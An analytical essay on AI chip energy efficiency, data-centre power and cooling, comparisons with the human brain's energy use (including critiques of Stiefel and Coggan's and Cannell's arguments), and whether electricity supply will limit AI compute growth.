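Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (October 2024) does not include the B200 or later chips. The most efficient chip it covers in FP16 is Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1 trillion operations per joule. Rubin is no more efficient than that in FP16.

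In the four years between the H100 and Rubin, efficiency rose 1.2-fold in FP16, or about 5 percent a year, and 2.7-fold in FP8, or 28 percent a year. Both gains are below the trend of 40 percent a year, which would have produced a 3.8-fold increase. Efficiency beat the trend only if FP8 on the H100 is compared with FP4 on Rubin, which gives a 5.4-fold gain, or 52 percent a year. Progress within a single format was already below the trend between the V100 and the H100, when FP16 efficiency rose by about 28 percent a year.

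Whether 2026 chips keep to the trend therefore depends on how much work AI developers can do in 4 bits. Running finished models in FP4 is already common. When SemiAnalysis tested the speed of various chips running DeepSeek's V4 model, most of its set-ups stored some weights in FP4 and the rest in FP8. Training is more sensitive to rounding errors because it adds up a very large number of small changes to the weights, so the FP8 rate of 28 percent a year is the safer guide for training.

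While power is doubling every year, slower efficiency gains would not reduce the growth of total compute much. If efficiency improved by 28 percent a year, total compute would still grow 2.6-fold a year, or about 110-fold in five years instead of about 170-fold.

### Racks and cooling

Operators install GPUs in racks, cabinets that hold dozens of chips along with ordinary processors, network links and power supplies. A rack of 72 B200 GPUs draws about 120 kilowatts. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide by the server maker 2CRSi, gives 190 to 230 kilowatts or more for a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* (2025) reports that Nvidia plans racks of up to 600 kilowatts for Rubin Ultra, which it intends to ship in the second half of 2027.

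Air cannot practically remove this much heat from one cabinet. The heat that a fluid carries away is

**heat per second = volume of fluid per second × heat capacity per unit of volume × rise in temperature**

and a litre of water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat per degree as a litre of air. To carry away 200 kilowatts with a temperature rise of 15 degrees, a rack would need about 11 cubic metres of air every second, but only 3.2 litres of water. In a liquid-cooled rack, water flows through metal cold plates that sit on top of the chips. Chu and colleagues report that liquid removes about 85 percent of the heat from the trays of chips in a B200 rack, while fans remove the rest. Rubin's trays use liquid for all of it and have no fans.

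Rubin's cooling water can enter at 45 degrees Celsius. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) explains that outside air can often cool water this warm without a chiller, the refrigeration machine used at many sites. That leaves more of the site's electricity for computing.

Wires inside the rack also lose energy. The loss is proportional to the square of the current, so engineers try to deliver power at a high voltage and lower it close to the chip. The circuit board that holds two Rubin GPUs and a processor draws about 4,800 watts. It needs 400 amperes at 12 volts but 96 at 50 volts, which reduces the loss in the same wire 17-fold. A 600-kilowatt rack would need 12,000 amperes at 50 volts. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Feynman GPUs Push Power Semi Content To $191,000* describes the industry's move to 800 volts, at which the same rack would need 750 amperes. Feynman is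 the generation Nvidia plans to launch in 2028, after Rubin.

Savings like these matter because GPUs use only about 40 percent of the power in an AI data centre, by Epoch AI's estimate for B200 systems. The GPUs in a 230-kilowatt Rubin rack use 166 kilowatts, or 72 percent of the rack's power, compared with about 65 percent in a B200 server. If overheads outside the rack stayed the same, the GPUs' share of the whole site's power would rise to about 45 percent. If warm-water cooling also halved the allowance for cooling and electrical losses, the share would reach about 53 percent. Even if all of a site's power went to GPUs, up from 40 percent now, the site could do at most 2.5 times as much computing.

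Nvidia says that a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2,500 watts for each one, including all overheads. But 40,000 GPUs fill 556 racks, which at 190 kilowatts each would draw 106 megawatts before any cooling, so the site could not run them all at full power at once. Nvidia expects to fit them in partly by smoothing the demand for power, according to ServeTheHome. In training, thousands of GPUs tend to start and stop work at the same moment, so a site has to reserve enough power for the peaks. Storing energy in the rack cuts the peak by 13 percent, and Nvidia expects smoothing and other measures together to allow up to 40 percent more GPUs for the same reserved power. These measures make better use of a site's grid connection, but they do not reduce the energy each operation uses.

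### Dettmers's case that GPUs have stopped improving

Dettmers, a computer scientist known for methods that run language models using fewer bits, writes in his December 2025 essay that we have essentially seen the last generation of significant GPU improvements.

Dettmers argues that any useful computation has to bring together information from different places and then combine it. With smaller transistors, combining data takes very little time and energy, but the time and energy needed to move data depend on how far it travels. For example, a processor's caches, the on-chip memories that hold data a core may need soon, all use the same technology, but the larger second- and third-level caches are slower than the small first-level one because their contents are farther from the core. Dettmers says that memory now takes up almost all the area of a chip. He writes that it would be easy to build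 a chip that does 10¹⁹ operations per second, but that it would be useless because memory could not supply it with numbers fast enough.

He says the resources needed to move data grow with the square of distance. This overstates the energy needed to send a bit, which is proportional to the length of the wire. The delay on a bare wire does grow with the square of its length, because resistance and capacitance both increase with length, but designers insert amplifiers along long wires to avoid this. His conclusion still holds, because the energy used for arithmetic has fallen faster than the energy used to move data.

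Dettmers says that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and that the gains since then have come from features that can each be added only once. He lists 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor), hardware for moving blocks of data, 8-bit arithmetic and finally 4-bit arithmetic. His own research looked for the number formats that give the best model performance for a given amount of memory, and he says that Nvidia built its findings into the B200's generation. He thinks any further change to the formats would either save memory but slow computation, or speed up computation but use more memory.

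That leaves improvements to whole racks, which he expects to run out in 2026 or 2027. He accepts that larger models trained with more compute get better, but argues that steady progress takes exponentially growing compute. Better GPUs used to supply much of that growth at roughly constant cost. He expects scaling to continue for one or two more years without them. He also thinks an AI more capable than humans would face the same limit, because there would be little left for it to improve in the hardware.

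Memory speeds support the first part of his case. Between the V100 and Rubin, the highest rated arithmetic speed rose 280-fold, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its main memory, rose only 21-fold. Per joule, arithmetic rose 36-fold and memory traffic 2.8-fold.

The growing gap makes the chips harder to use. To produce the next token (a word or part of a word) for one user, a simple language model reads each of its weights from memory once and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. If the chip serves many users at once, it can read each weight once for all of them. The number of users it needs before arithmetic, instead of memory, limits its speed is

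**users = (FLOP/s × bytes per weight) / (2 × bytes read per second)**

To keep its arithmetic units fully busy, a chip must serve about 140 users at once for the V100 in FP16, 295 for the H100 in FP8, 310 for the B200 in FP4 and 455 for Rubin in FP4. With 40 users, Rubin's arithmetic units would be busy less than 9 percent of the time. Long conversations reduce this share further, because the chip also has to read each user's earlier text, which it cannot share between users. Mixture-of-experts models also reduce it, because each token passes through only some of the weights, so fewer users share each one.

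### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who leads research on kernels (the low-level programs that run on GPUs) at the cloud company Together AI, published a direct reply to the claim that AI was reaching the limits of hardware. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argues that developers waste most of the capacity they already have. Recent training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often used only about 20 percent of their chips' rated speed, and running finished models often uses less than 10 percent. He expects better software, designed together with the hardware, to recover much of the rest, and mentions training in FP4 as another source of gains. He points out that developers trained the models of 2025 on older chips, so those models did not yet reflect the newest hardware.

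The 20 percent figure depends on which speed rating one divides by. DeepSeek reported that V3 used 37 billion weights per token, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.66 million GPU-hours. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, or 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per GPU. The GPUs had the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so this is 17 percent of their FP8 rating but 35 percent of their FP16 rating. V3 did much of its arithmetic in FP8, so the lower figure is the fairer measure of how much room for improvement remains.

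Raising utilisation from 20 percent to 60 percent would triple the output of existing chips, and raising it to 100 percent, the maximum, would multiply their output by five. The 40 percent trend would deliver the same gain in just under five years. Energy efficiency would improve less than output, because busy chips draw more power than idle ones. If a chip's power rose from 70 percent of its maximum to 100 percent as its output tripled, its useful work per joule would rise 2.1-fold.

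The two arguments conflict less than their titles suggest. Low utilisation when running models mostly results from the memory problem Dettmers describes, so software can recover the lost capacity only by reading less data or by using each number more often after reading it. Storing weights in fewer bits reduces the data read, and processing several users' requests together uses each weight more often.

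### How Rubin compares with both predictions

Rubin is a counterexample to Dettmers's claim that the last significant improvement had already happened. In FP8, a format the H100 also had, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the B200. It does 1.8 times as many operations per joule, slightly below the 1.96 times that two years of 40 percent annual growth would have given. Nvidia achieved these gains without a shorter number format, so halving the number of bits was not the only way left to improve performance. Memory bandwidth also rose 2.4-fold, to 19.2 terabytes per second, although Chu and colleagues report that Nvidia had aimed for 22 and that memory suppliers struggled to reach that speed.

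He was closer to the truth about precision, because the gains are now confined to low-precision arithmetic and FP16 efficiency has stalled. ServeTheHome reports that at the Hot Chips conference in 2026, Nvidia described moving from FP8 to FP4 and then to skipping zeros, and said that adding more raw arithmetic was not enough. Skipping zeros is another feature that can be added only once, and even if it works as advertised, it raises Rubin's FP4 speed by a factor of 1.4.

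Nvidia claims much larger gains for whole systems than the ratings suggest. It says that a Rubin rack produces up to 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as a B200 rack when running the model Kimi-K2-Thinking, and ServeTheHome reports a claimed gain of up to 30 times over the B300 on long tasks. Jon Peddie Research notes that a similar tenfold claim rests on one of Nvidia's internal workloads. The gains are largest when each user receives tokens very quickly, because the older rack can then serve few users at once and uses its power inefficiently. They are smaller for operators who can accept slower answers.

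Nvidia projects that training a large mixture-of-experts model in a month would take a quarter as many Rubin GPUs as B200s. Each Rubin GPU draws up to 1.9 times as much power, so the GPUs would use about half as much energy. That is close to the saving implied by the 1.8-fold gain in rated efficiency.

Independent data suggest that some of the system-level gain is real. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through many steps on a task, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. Agentic capacity per unit of rated compute therefore rose nearly 1.8-fold. Epoch AI's capacity measure covers memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Fu is right that rated speeds miss an important source of progress, but much of that progress came from new hardware, while his argument was mainly about using existing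 chips better.

Even the pessimistic estimate of the efficiency ceiling for conventional chips is about 16 times Rubin's FP4 efficiency. Rubin Ultra, the next step on Nvidia's roadmap, may not come much closer, because adding dies raises power along with speed. TweakTown's *NVIDIA shows off its next-gen Vera Rubin Superchip at GTC Washington* describes it as having four large dies per GPU instead of two.

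## The comparison with the brain's energy use

A human brain runs on 12 to 20 watts, while one of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs draws up to 2,300 watts. Some critics infer from this gap that a machine more intelligent than people would need more power than any country generates. Whether they are right depends on how much computing a mind requires and how many operations the hardware can perform per joule.

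### Stiefel and Coggan's equation

The most direct published version of this argument comes from Stiefel and Coggan, of the NeuroLinx Research Institute in California. They estimate the power that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would need by multiplying four numbers:

**E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s**

E_brain is the power one human brain uses, which they put at 12 watts. The factor f is how many times more energy computers need than a brain to do the same computation, which they put at 2.7 × 10¹³. G is the number of brains the machine has to match. They use the world's population of 8 billion, because people solve problems far better together than alone. The factor s is the margin by which the machine must surpass humans. They set it at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, and people often compare the gap between an ASI and humans to the gap between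 humans and apes.

The product is 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts. If the machine has to surpass only one person, G is 1 and the result is 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts. Even this lower figure is about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States in early 2022, which was about 1.2 × 10¹² watts. Stiefel and Coggan compare their equation to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy, and invite readers to substitute other values. They expect any reasonable values to give a result orders of magnitude above the power supply of a large industrial country.

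The value of s is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. By this reasoning, a threefold difference in brain size and power separates a species that cannot understand human technology from the one that built it. A machine that already matched one person would then need only three times the power to surpass human ability by the same margin.

Setting G at 8 billion is also hard to defend. Most people spend most of their thought on running their own lives, and millions do the same jobs. An AI that speeds up its own improvement has to match only the people who do AI research, a tiny fraction of the world's population. But reducing G to 1 still leaves an impossible requirement, so the argument depends mainly on f.

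### The simulation behind the inefficiency factor

Stiefel and Coggan derive f from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. The calculation has four steps:

- Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts, and the computer needed more than 8 hours to reproduce one second of brain activity.
- A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so a simulation of the whole brain would draw 2.7 gigawatts.
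- Dividing this by the brain's 12 watts gives an inefficiency of 9 × 10⁸, according to the article.
- The simulation ran about 30,000 times slower than a real brain, so matching the brain's speed multiplies the factor by 30,000, to 2.7 × 10¹³.

The third step contains an arithmetic error. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10⁸, a quarter of the printed figure. With the correct value, f is about 6.8 × 10¹² and the two totals fall to 1.9 × 10²⁴ and 2.4 × 10¹⁴ watts. The lower total is still 200 times the capacity of the United States, so the error alone does not change the conclusion.

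The choice of computer matters more. The machine in the example performs 1.46 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 270 kilowatts, or 5.4 billion operations per joule. Stiefel and Coggan's figures for Frontier, the fastest supercomputer when they wrote, work out to 80 billion per joule, about 15 times as many.

They also accept that a machine could do what a brain does without copying its biology, and that this might cut power use by a factor of 1,000. They say this would reduce the problem without solving it. But a thousandth of the corrected single-brain figure is 240 gigawatts, a fifth of US generating capacity, and hardware as efficient as Frontier would cut that to 16 gigawatts. By their own numbers, a machine three times as capable as one person would not need more power than a large country has.

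### Whether equal intelligence needs equal computation

Stiefel and Coggan assume that two systems can be equally intelligent only if they carry out computations of similar complexity in the same time. They compare the systems to a car and an ox, which are built differently but do the same work to pull a cart a given distance. They rule out "shortcuts" through clever programming.

The number of operations a mental task takes depends on the method used, whereas the weight of the cart and the friction of the road fix the work needed to pull it. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time takes 999 additions, but multiplying 1,000 by 1,001 and halving the result gives the same answer in two operations.

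In their example, the computer runs at 1.46 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 8 hours to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons, which allows up to 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A whole human brain would need 4.2 × 10²³ operations per second of simulated activity at the same rate per neuron. At body temperature the Landauer limit is about 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joule per erased bit, so a brain using 20 watts can erase at most 6.7 × 10²¹ bits per second. The simulation would therefore do about 60 operations for every bit the brain could erase, or about six if the computer ran at a tenth of its rated speed. Unless the brain uses some form of reversible computing, most of the simulation's arithmetic goes into modelling electricity and chemistry numerically and has no counterpart in the brain's own information processing.

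In an interview with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, the physicist Jared Kaplan said he thought that limits based on Landauer's principle counted against the view that matching the brain takes as much computing power as a very detailed biophysical simulation.

Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, answered an earlier version of the objection. The physicist Lawrence Krauss had claimed in 2015 that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts (10¹³ watts), and that improvements in efficiency would take about 120 years to close the gap with the brain. Sandberg calculated that, since the average computer of the time used about 25 nanojoules per operation, 10 terawatts implies 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, more than almost any published estimate for the brain. A good graphics card already used only 0.04 nanojoules per operation,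 which would have reduced Krauss's figure to 16 gigawatts.

Sandberg's main argument is that simulating a brain and building an AI are different tasks with largely unrelated energy requirements. Even among simulations, energy use depends on the level of detail. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the electric currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond. A simplified model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 and produces the right behaviour for many purposes.

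An AI doesn't have to simulate neurons. A computer sorts a thousand items in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour because people have to sort using slow, general-purpose thought. Sandberg concludes that the brain proves only that a mind can run on as little power as the brain uses. Other designs might need far less or far more, so his argument undermines Krauss's reassurance but doesn't establish that AI will use little power.

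### Estimates of the brain's computing power

Carlsmith's *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain* gives a central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. One of Carlsmith's four methods is to estimate the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform the same tasks. A rough version starts from the brain's 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions between neurons. Each handles a signal about once every two seconds, for a total of 10¹⁴ signals per second. If handling one signal is equivalent to between one and ten operations, the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

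An H100 is rated at almost exactly 10¹⁵ FP16 FLOP/s and uses 700 watts, about 60 times the brain's 12, so f falls from 2.7 × 10¹³ to 60. The table shows the effect on the equation with s kept at 3.

| Basis for f | f | Power to surpass one person | Power to surpass 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.7 × 10¹³ | 9.7 × 10¹⁴ W | 7.8 × 10²⁴ W |
| Division corrected | 6.8 × 10¹² | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ W | 1.9 × 10²⁴ W |
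| Also without biological detail | 6.8 × 10⁹ | 2.4 × 10¹¹ W | 1.9 × 10²¹ W |
| Carlsmith's estimate on H100s | 60 | 2,100 W | 1.7 × 10¹³ W |

The last row includes only the power used by the GPUs, running at full speed. At 40 percent utilisation and with the overheads of a typical AI data centre, surpassing one person would take about six times as much power, or 13 kilowatts. Matching the whole of humanity would still take far more power than the United States has. A system equal to a million people, each three times as capable as a normal human, would need about 13 gigawatts.

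Carlsmith's figure is uncertain by several orders of magnitude, and other methods give very different estimates. Sandberg reports that Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, estimated 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second in 1989 from the energy that nerve signals use. The research group AI Impacts collected several published estimates and found a median of 10¹⁸. The next table shows how much power H100s would need to match each estimate, based on their FP16 rating.

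| Estimate | Operations per second | Power on H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle, low end | 10¹³ | 7 W |
| Carlsmith | 10¹⁵ | 700 W |
| Merkle, high end | 10¹⁶ | 7 kW |
| AI Impacts, median | 10¹⁸ | 700 kW |
| Implied by Krauss | 4 × 10²⁰ | 280 MW |
| Blue Brain simulation, scaled up | 4.2 × 10²³ | 300 GW |

Only the last row comes near the power capacity of a large country, and it is optimistic, because a detailed biological simulation would probably need more than 16 bits of precision. At the AI Impacts median, one mind would use as much power as about six racks of B200 GPUs. Human-level AI would then be expensive to run in large numbers, but a single data centre could easily power it.

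None of these figures is a minimum. As a comment under *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* points out, Carlsmith warns that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way. He estimates how much computing power would probably be enough with the right software, which may be very hard to write.

They also cover only arithmetic, not memory. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimates that a 2021 GPU had less than a thousandth of the memory a brain-sized network needs. He would spread the network over about 1,000 GPUs and run 1,000 copies at once, so that the copies could share the stored weights. The GPUs would draw about a megawatt in total, or one kilowatt per copy.

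### What current systems use

Developers rarely publish how much energy a model uses on a particular task, but chip ratings allow an estimate. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token, which requires about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ operations. On an H100 running at 10 percent of its rated FP8 efficiency, those operations take about 0.65 joules, including data-centre overheads. A million tokens, roughly the length of seven or eight novels, therefore take 0.18 kilowatt-hours, which is close to the 0.16 kilowatt-hours that a 20-watt brain uses in an eight-hour working day.

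Larger models and longer documents take more energy, and a model may need many attempts at a hard problem. But if this model needed a hundred million tokens to do an expert's daily work, it would use about 110 times as much energy as the expert's brain. That ratio is still 11 orders of magnitude below Stiefel and Coggan's factor.

They would probably reply that producing text is not the kind of intelligence they mean. They exclude success in limited areas such as chess, navigating mazes and writing, and require a machine to match the highest human abilities, including agency and adaptation. They say that even building a footpath took more computational performance than any AI of 2023 could deliver. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, restate the equation's conclusion and add that no AI model even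 attempts the "dynamical thinking" at which humans excel. They also say that AI systems typically cannot learn from a single example, as people and animals often do.

These may be real weaknesses in what AI can do, but they support an argument about energy only if the missing abilities would take enormously more computation. Neither article shows that they would. Stiefel and Coggan reject the view that only living things can have agency, so they cannot treat agency as something a machine could never acquire.

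The brain's energy advantage is clearest in learning. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) stresses that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems. At 20 watts, a brain uses 5.3 megawatt-hours in its first 30 years. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP at a one-gigawatt site with GB200 systems uses about 82 gigawatt-hours, roughly 15,000 times as much.

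However, a brain's learning serves only one person, while developers can copy a trained model. Divided among a million copies running at once, the model's training energy comes to 82 kilowatt-hours each, less than 2 percent of what the brain used.

This saving would shrink if each copy had to keep learning separately. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as running a finished model. Energy use would rise more because copies with different weights can no longer share each reading of the memory. For a model that reads 37 gigabytes per token, an H100 serving one user at a time would need about 19 joules per token instead of 0.65, not counting the energy needed to update the weights. This increase of about 30-fold is serious, but tiny compared with the gap that Stiefel and Coggan claim.

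### Cannell's case for a slow takeoff

Cannell also starts from the brain's efficiency, but he does not think power will prevent human-level AI. He argues that the brain is already close to the practical limit for its kind of computing. If so, AI will reach human level only when hardware has little room left to improve, and progress after that will be slow.

Cannell argues mainly against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of the idea that AI could improve itself suddenly and catastrophically. Yudkowsky has estimated that the brain's energy efficiency is about six orders of magnitude below the thermodynamic limit. Cannell reasons that if the practical limits were that far away, hardware could improve a millionfold after AI matched the brain. At recent rates this would take perhaps two decades, but an AI that designed its own chips might do it much faster.

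To show that the room is much smaller, Cannell estimates the least energy that the brain's wiring could use. He treats a wire as a row of tiles about one nanometre long, each of which needs a minimum amount of energy to pass on a bit. For reliable signals he puts this at about one electronvolt, or roughly 10⁻¹⁹ joule. With 10 bits per second passing along each fibre, and about 10¹⁸ nanometres (a million kilometres) of fibre in total, the brain needs

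**10 bits/s × 10¹⁸ nm × 10⁻¹⁹ J per bit per nm ≈ 1 W**

Less reliable signals would lower this to about 0.1 watts. He estimates another 0.1 to 1 watt for the synapses, assuming that each does the equivalent of an 8-bit multiplication with about 100,000 charged particles. He puts the brain's actual power at about 10 watts, which is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit.

### The dispute over the limit

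Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel organised a contest to test these claims, and it drew more than a hundred technical comments. One of the four winners, Steven Byrnes, rejected the model of a wire as a row of tiles. When a chip slowly raises the voltage at one end of a short wire, the whole wire rises together. No part of it copies a bit from its neighbour, so there is no reason to assume that each nanometre requires a minimum energy.

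Another winner, who writes as spxtr, used a rigid coaxial cable 100 metres long as a counterexample. The cable loses about 90 percent of a one-watt signal, but can in theory carry about 160 billion bits per second. That is a loss of less than 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, compared with Cannell's lowest figure of about 10. Such a cable is far too thick for a chip or a brain, so the example shows only that the limit is not a law of physics.

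The C V² formula for switching energy explains why Cannell's estimate looked right. A millimetre of wire on a chip uses about 200 femtojoules per cycle at 1 volt, and his estimate at that voltage is about 100. But at 0.1 volts the same wire uses 2 femtojoules, a fifth of his estimate for that voltage. His estimate is close to what chips use at the voltages their designers chose, but that does not make it a minimum.

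A third winner, DaemonicSigil, objected in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that Cannell had presented engineering difficulties as thermodynamic limits. Thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy. A computer also doesn't have to multiply in analog form, as Cannell assumes synapses do. By DaemonicSigil's calculation, a digital 8-bit multiplication could in principle take less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 in Cannell's estimate.

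Cannell replied that he meant only conventional computers, which cannot recover the energy of their signals. He agreed that he should say so more consistently. He regards reversible computing as too far from practical use to matter for near-term AI. Gietelink Oldenziel, who described himself as a layman, wrote in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that he had been sympathetic to Cannell's view but had become much more sceptical. He added that the tile model seemed "likely invalid".

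Biology gives further reason to doubt that the brain is near a physical limit on energy efficiency. A commenter under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* pointed out that a single signal across a synapse involves about 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter, which the cell must then pump back. Cannell answered that a synapse also stores and updates a weight, so it does much more than pass on one bit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, Riedel, a physicist, thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit.

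David Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation, leaned towards the opposite view in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020). Because the brain uses so much of the body's energy, he presumed that evolution had highly optimised it for thermodynamic efficiency. Both physicists could be right, since evolution can find a design that is very good for living cells but still far less efficient than physics allows.

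Some support for Cannell's conclusion about conventional chips does not depend on his model of wires. If the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 12 watts, it does 8.3 × 10¹³ operations per joule, between five and six times Rubin's FP4 rating. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the ceiling for conventional chips is 56 times that brain figure, and their pessimistic estimate is about three times. Both are much closer to Cannell's view than to a millionfold margin. But if the brain does only 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, Rubin's rated operations per joule already exceed the brain's.

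### Why efficiency does not cap a larger machine

Even if Cannell is right about efficiency, a machine can also become more capable by using more power. The brain had to run on scarce food, fit inside a skull and stay cool with less than a litre of blood a minute. A data centre has none of these constraints. One commenter on Cannell's post pointed out that birds travel efficiently, but aeroplanes burn far more fuel and cross the Atlantic much faster.

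A one-gigawatt site with GB200 systems does about 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s of useful work at 40 percent utilisation. By Carlsmith's central estimate, that equals the computing power of 340,000 brains, although the hardware is much less efficient than a brain. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, another of Cannell's essays, similarly argued that a superintelligence could simply build a brain the size of a factory.

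Cannell accepts much of this. He calculates that the world's entire power supply could run 250 million human-level AIs at 20 kilowatts each, and he expects GPU shortages to matter before electricity shortages. He still argues against a sudden takeoff, because an AI that needs a hundred times as much hardware has to wait for people or machines to build it.

That is a reasonable argument against a takeoff driven by hardware, but the scenario Cannell opposes begins with an AI rewriting its own software. Better algorithms could reduce the number of operations a task needs, and limits on wires and synapses do not cap that reduction. Cannell argues separately that the brain's algorithms are also close to the best available, based partly on evidence that neural networks trained on images develop features like those in the visual cortex. He concedes that this argument is "softer and less quantitative"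 than the one about hardware.

Byrnes disputed the wire estimates in detail, but wrote in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that he did not think the disagreement directly mattered for the danger from AI. Some of Cannell's other critics accept his physics but reject his conclusion about takeoff. One noted that a few million human-level AIs, each thinking a thousand times faster than a person, would transform the world even if they were no more efficient than brains.

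## Whether electricity supply limits total AI compute

At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips needed about 30 gigawatts, a little under 1 percent of average world electricity use. If AI chip sales keep growing at their present rate, the chips will need more than 500 gigawatts by the end of 2030. That is about four times the amount in current forecasts, so electricity will probably slow the growth of AI computing this decade. Most of the obstacles are delays, such as waits for grid connections or turbines, and the evidence for a fixed limit near present levels is weak.

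### Reconciling the estimates

Published figures for AI's electricity use differ mainly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's figure of 30 gigawatts is a capacity, meaning the power that AI data centres would draw with all their chips busy, including cooling and other overheads. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates the energy that data centres of all kinds actually use. Its estimate for 2025 is 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours), an average of 55 gigawatts over the year.

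All data centres together have a capacity of about 120 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, which cites the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*. On average, they draw roughly half that much. The IEA explains that operators fill new buildings with servers gradually and often reserve a larger grid connection than they need at first.

AI's share of the 485 TWh can be estimated from the IEA's forecasts. The agency expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030. *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, puts the increase by the end of the decade at about 350 TWh a year. If use triples, that increase is twice the 2025 amount, which would put AI's use in 2025 at about 175 TWh, an average of 20 gigawatts. This is compatible with a capacity of 30 gigawatts at the end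 of the year, because capacity was lower earlier in the year and chips are not always busy.

The IEA's main 2026 report on AI projected that all data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3 percent of world demand. Its *World Energy Outlook*, published later that year, projects a slightly higher 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The *Outlook* also projects that data centre capacity will double from 120 to 240 gigawatts, with AI accounting for three-quarters of the increase, or 90 gigawatts. If AI had 40 to 50 gigawatts by autumn 2026, that increase would bring it to about 130 or 140.

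Forecasts for the United States point to a similar total. The AI developer Anthropic expects the country's AI sector to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, and Ostrovsky thinks it could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade. For comparison, all of American industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025. Epoch AI found that the United States owned about 75 percent of the computing power in its dataset of AI supercomputers. If that share holds, 100 gigawatts in the United States would mean about 133 gigawatts worldwide.

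### The largest sites

The IEA also uses satellite images to track the construction of large sites built specifically for AI. Tom's Hardware reports that the agency is tracking 93 sites, whose capacity grew from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in two years. They should reach about 50 gigawatts when complete, an average of 540 megawatts each. The 17 gigawatts is the agency's estimate of what the sites could draw in September 2026. The IEA's earlier report said that the capacity of such sites had more than tripled in 18 months, which is slower than the more recent tenfold growth in 24 months.

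Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest is in smaller or older data centres.

Epoch AI reports that since mid-2024 the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity every seven months. Power capacity has thus grown 2.3-fold a year and computing capacity 3.3-fold, which implies that computing capacity per watt has grown about 43 percent a year, close to the 40 percent trend in energy efficiency. In August 2024 the largest site was Google's in Papillion, Nebraska, with the computing capacity of 80,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the current leader, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly 19 times as much.

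A gigawatt-scale site takes about 2.1 years to build. Epoch AI measures this from the start of construction, using satellite images, permits and company statements, so it excludes the time spent finding land and applying for a grid connection. If the power capacity of the largest site keeps doubling every ten months, it will grow 5.7-fold in 2.1 years. Today's largest sites are approaching one gigawatt, so a developer who starts building now would need to plan for more than five gigawatts to have the world's largest site on completion.

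Known plans are smaller than that. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, while the seven-month trend implies at least 6 million. Another site could overtake Hyperion, but it would already have to be under construction. Much of the planned capacity is also not yet running. Stargate, OpenAI's programme of American data centres, had 0.3 gigawatts in operation in Abilene, Texas, in April 2026, and Epoch AI projected that it would have more than 9 gigawatts across seven sites by 2029.

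### How fast power would have to grow

Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Dividing this by the growth in efficiency gives the growth in the power that the new chips need:

**2.5 / 1.4 ≈ 1.8 times as much each year**

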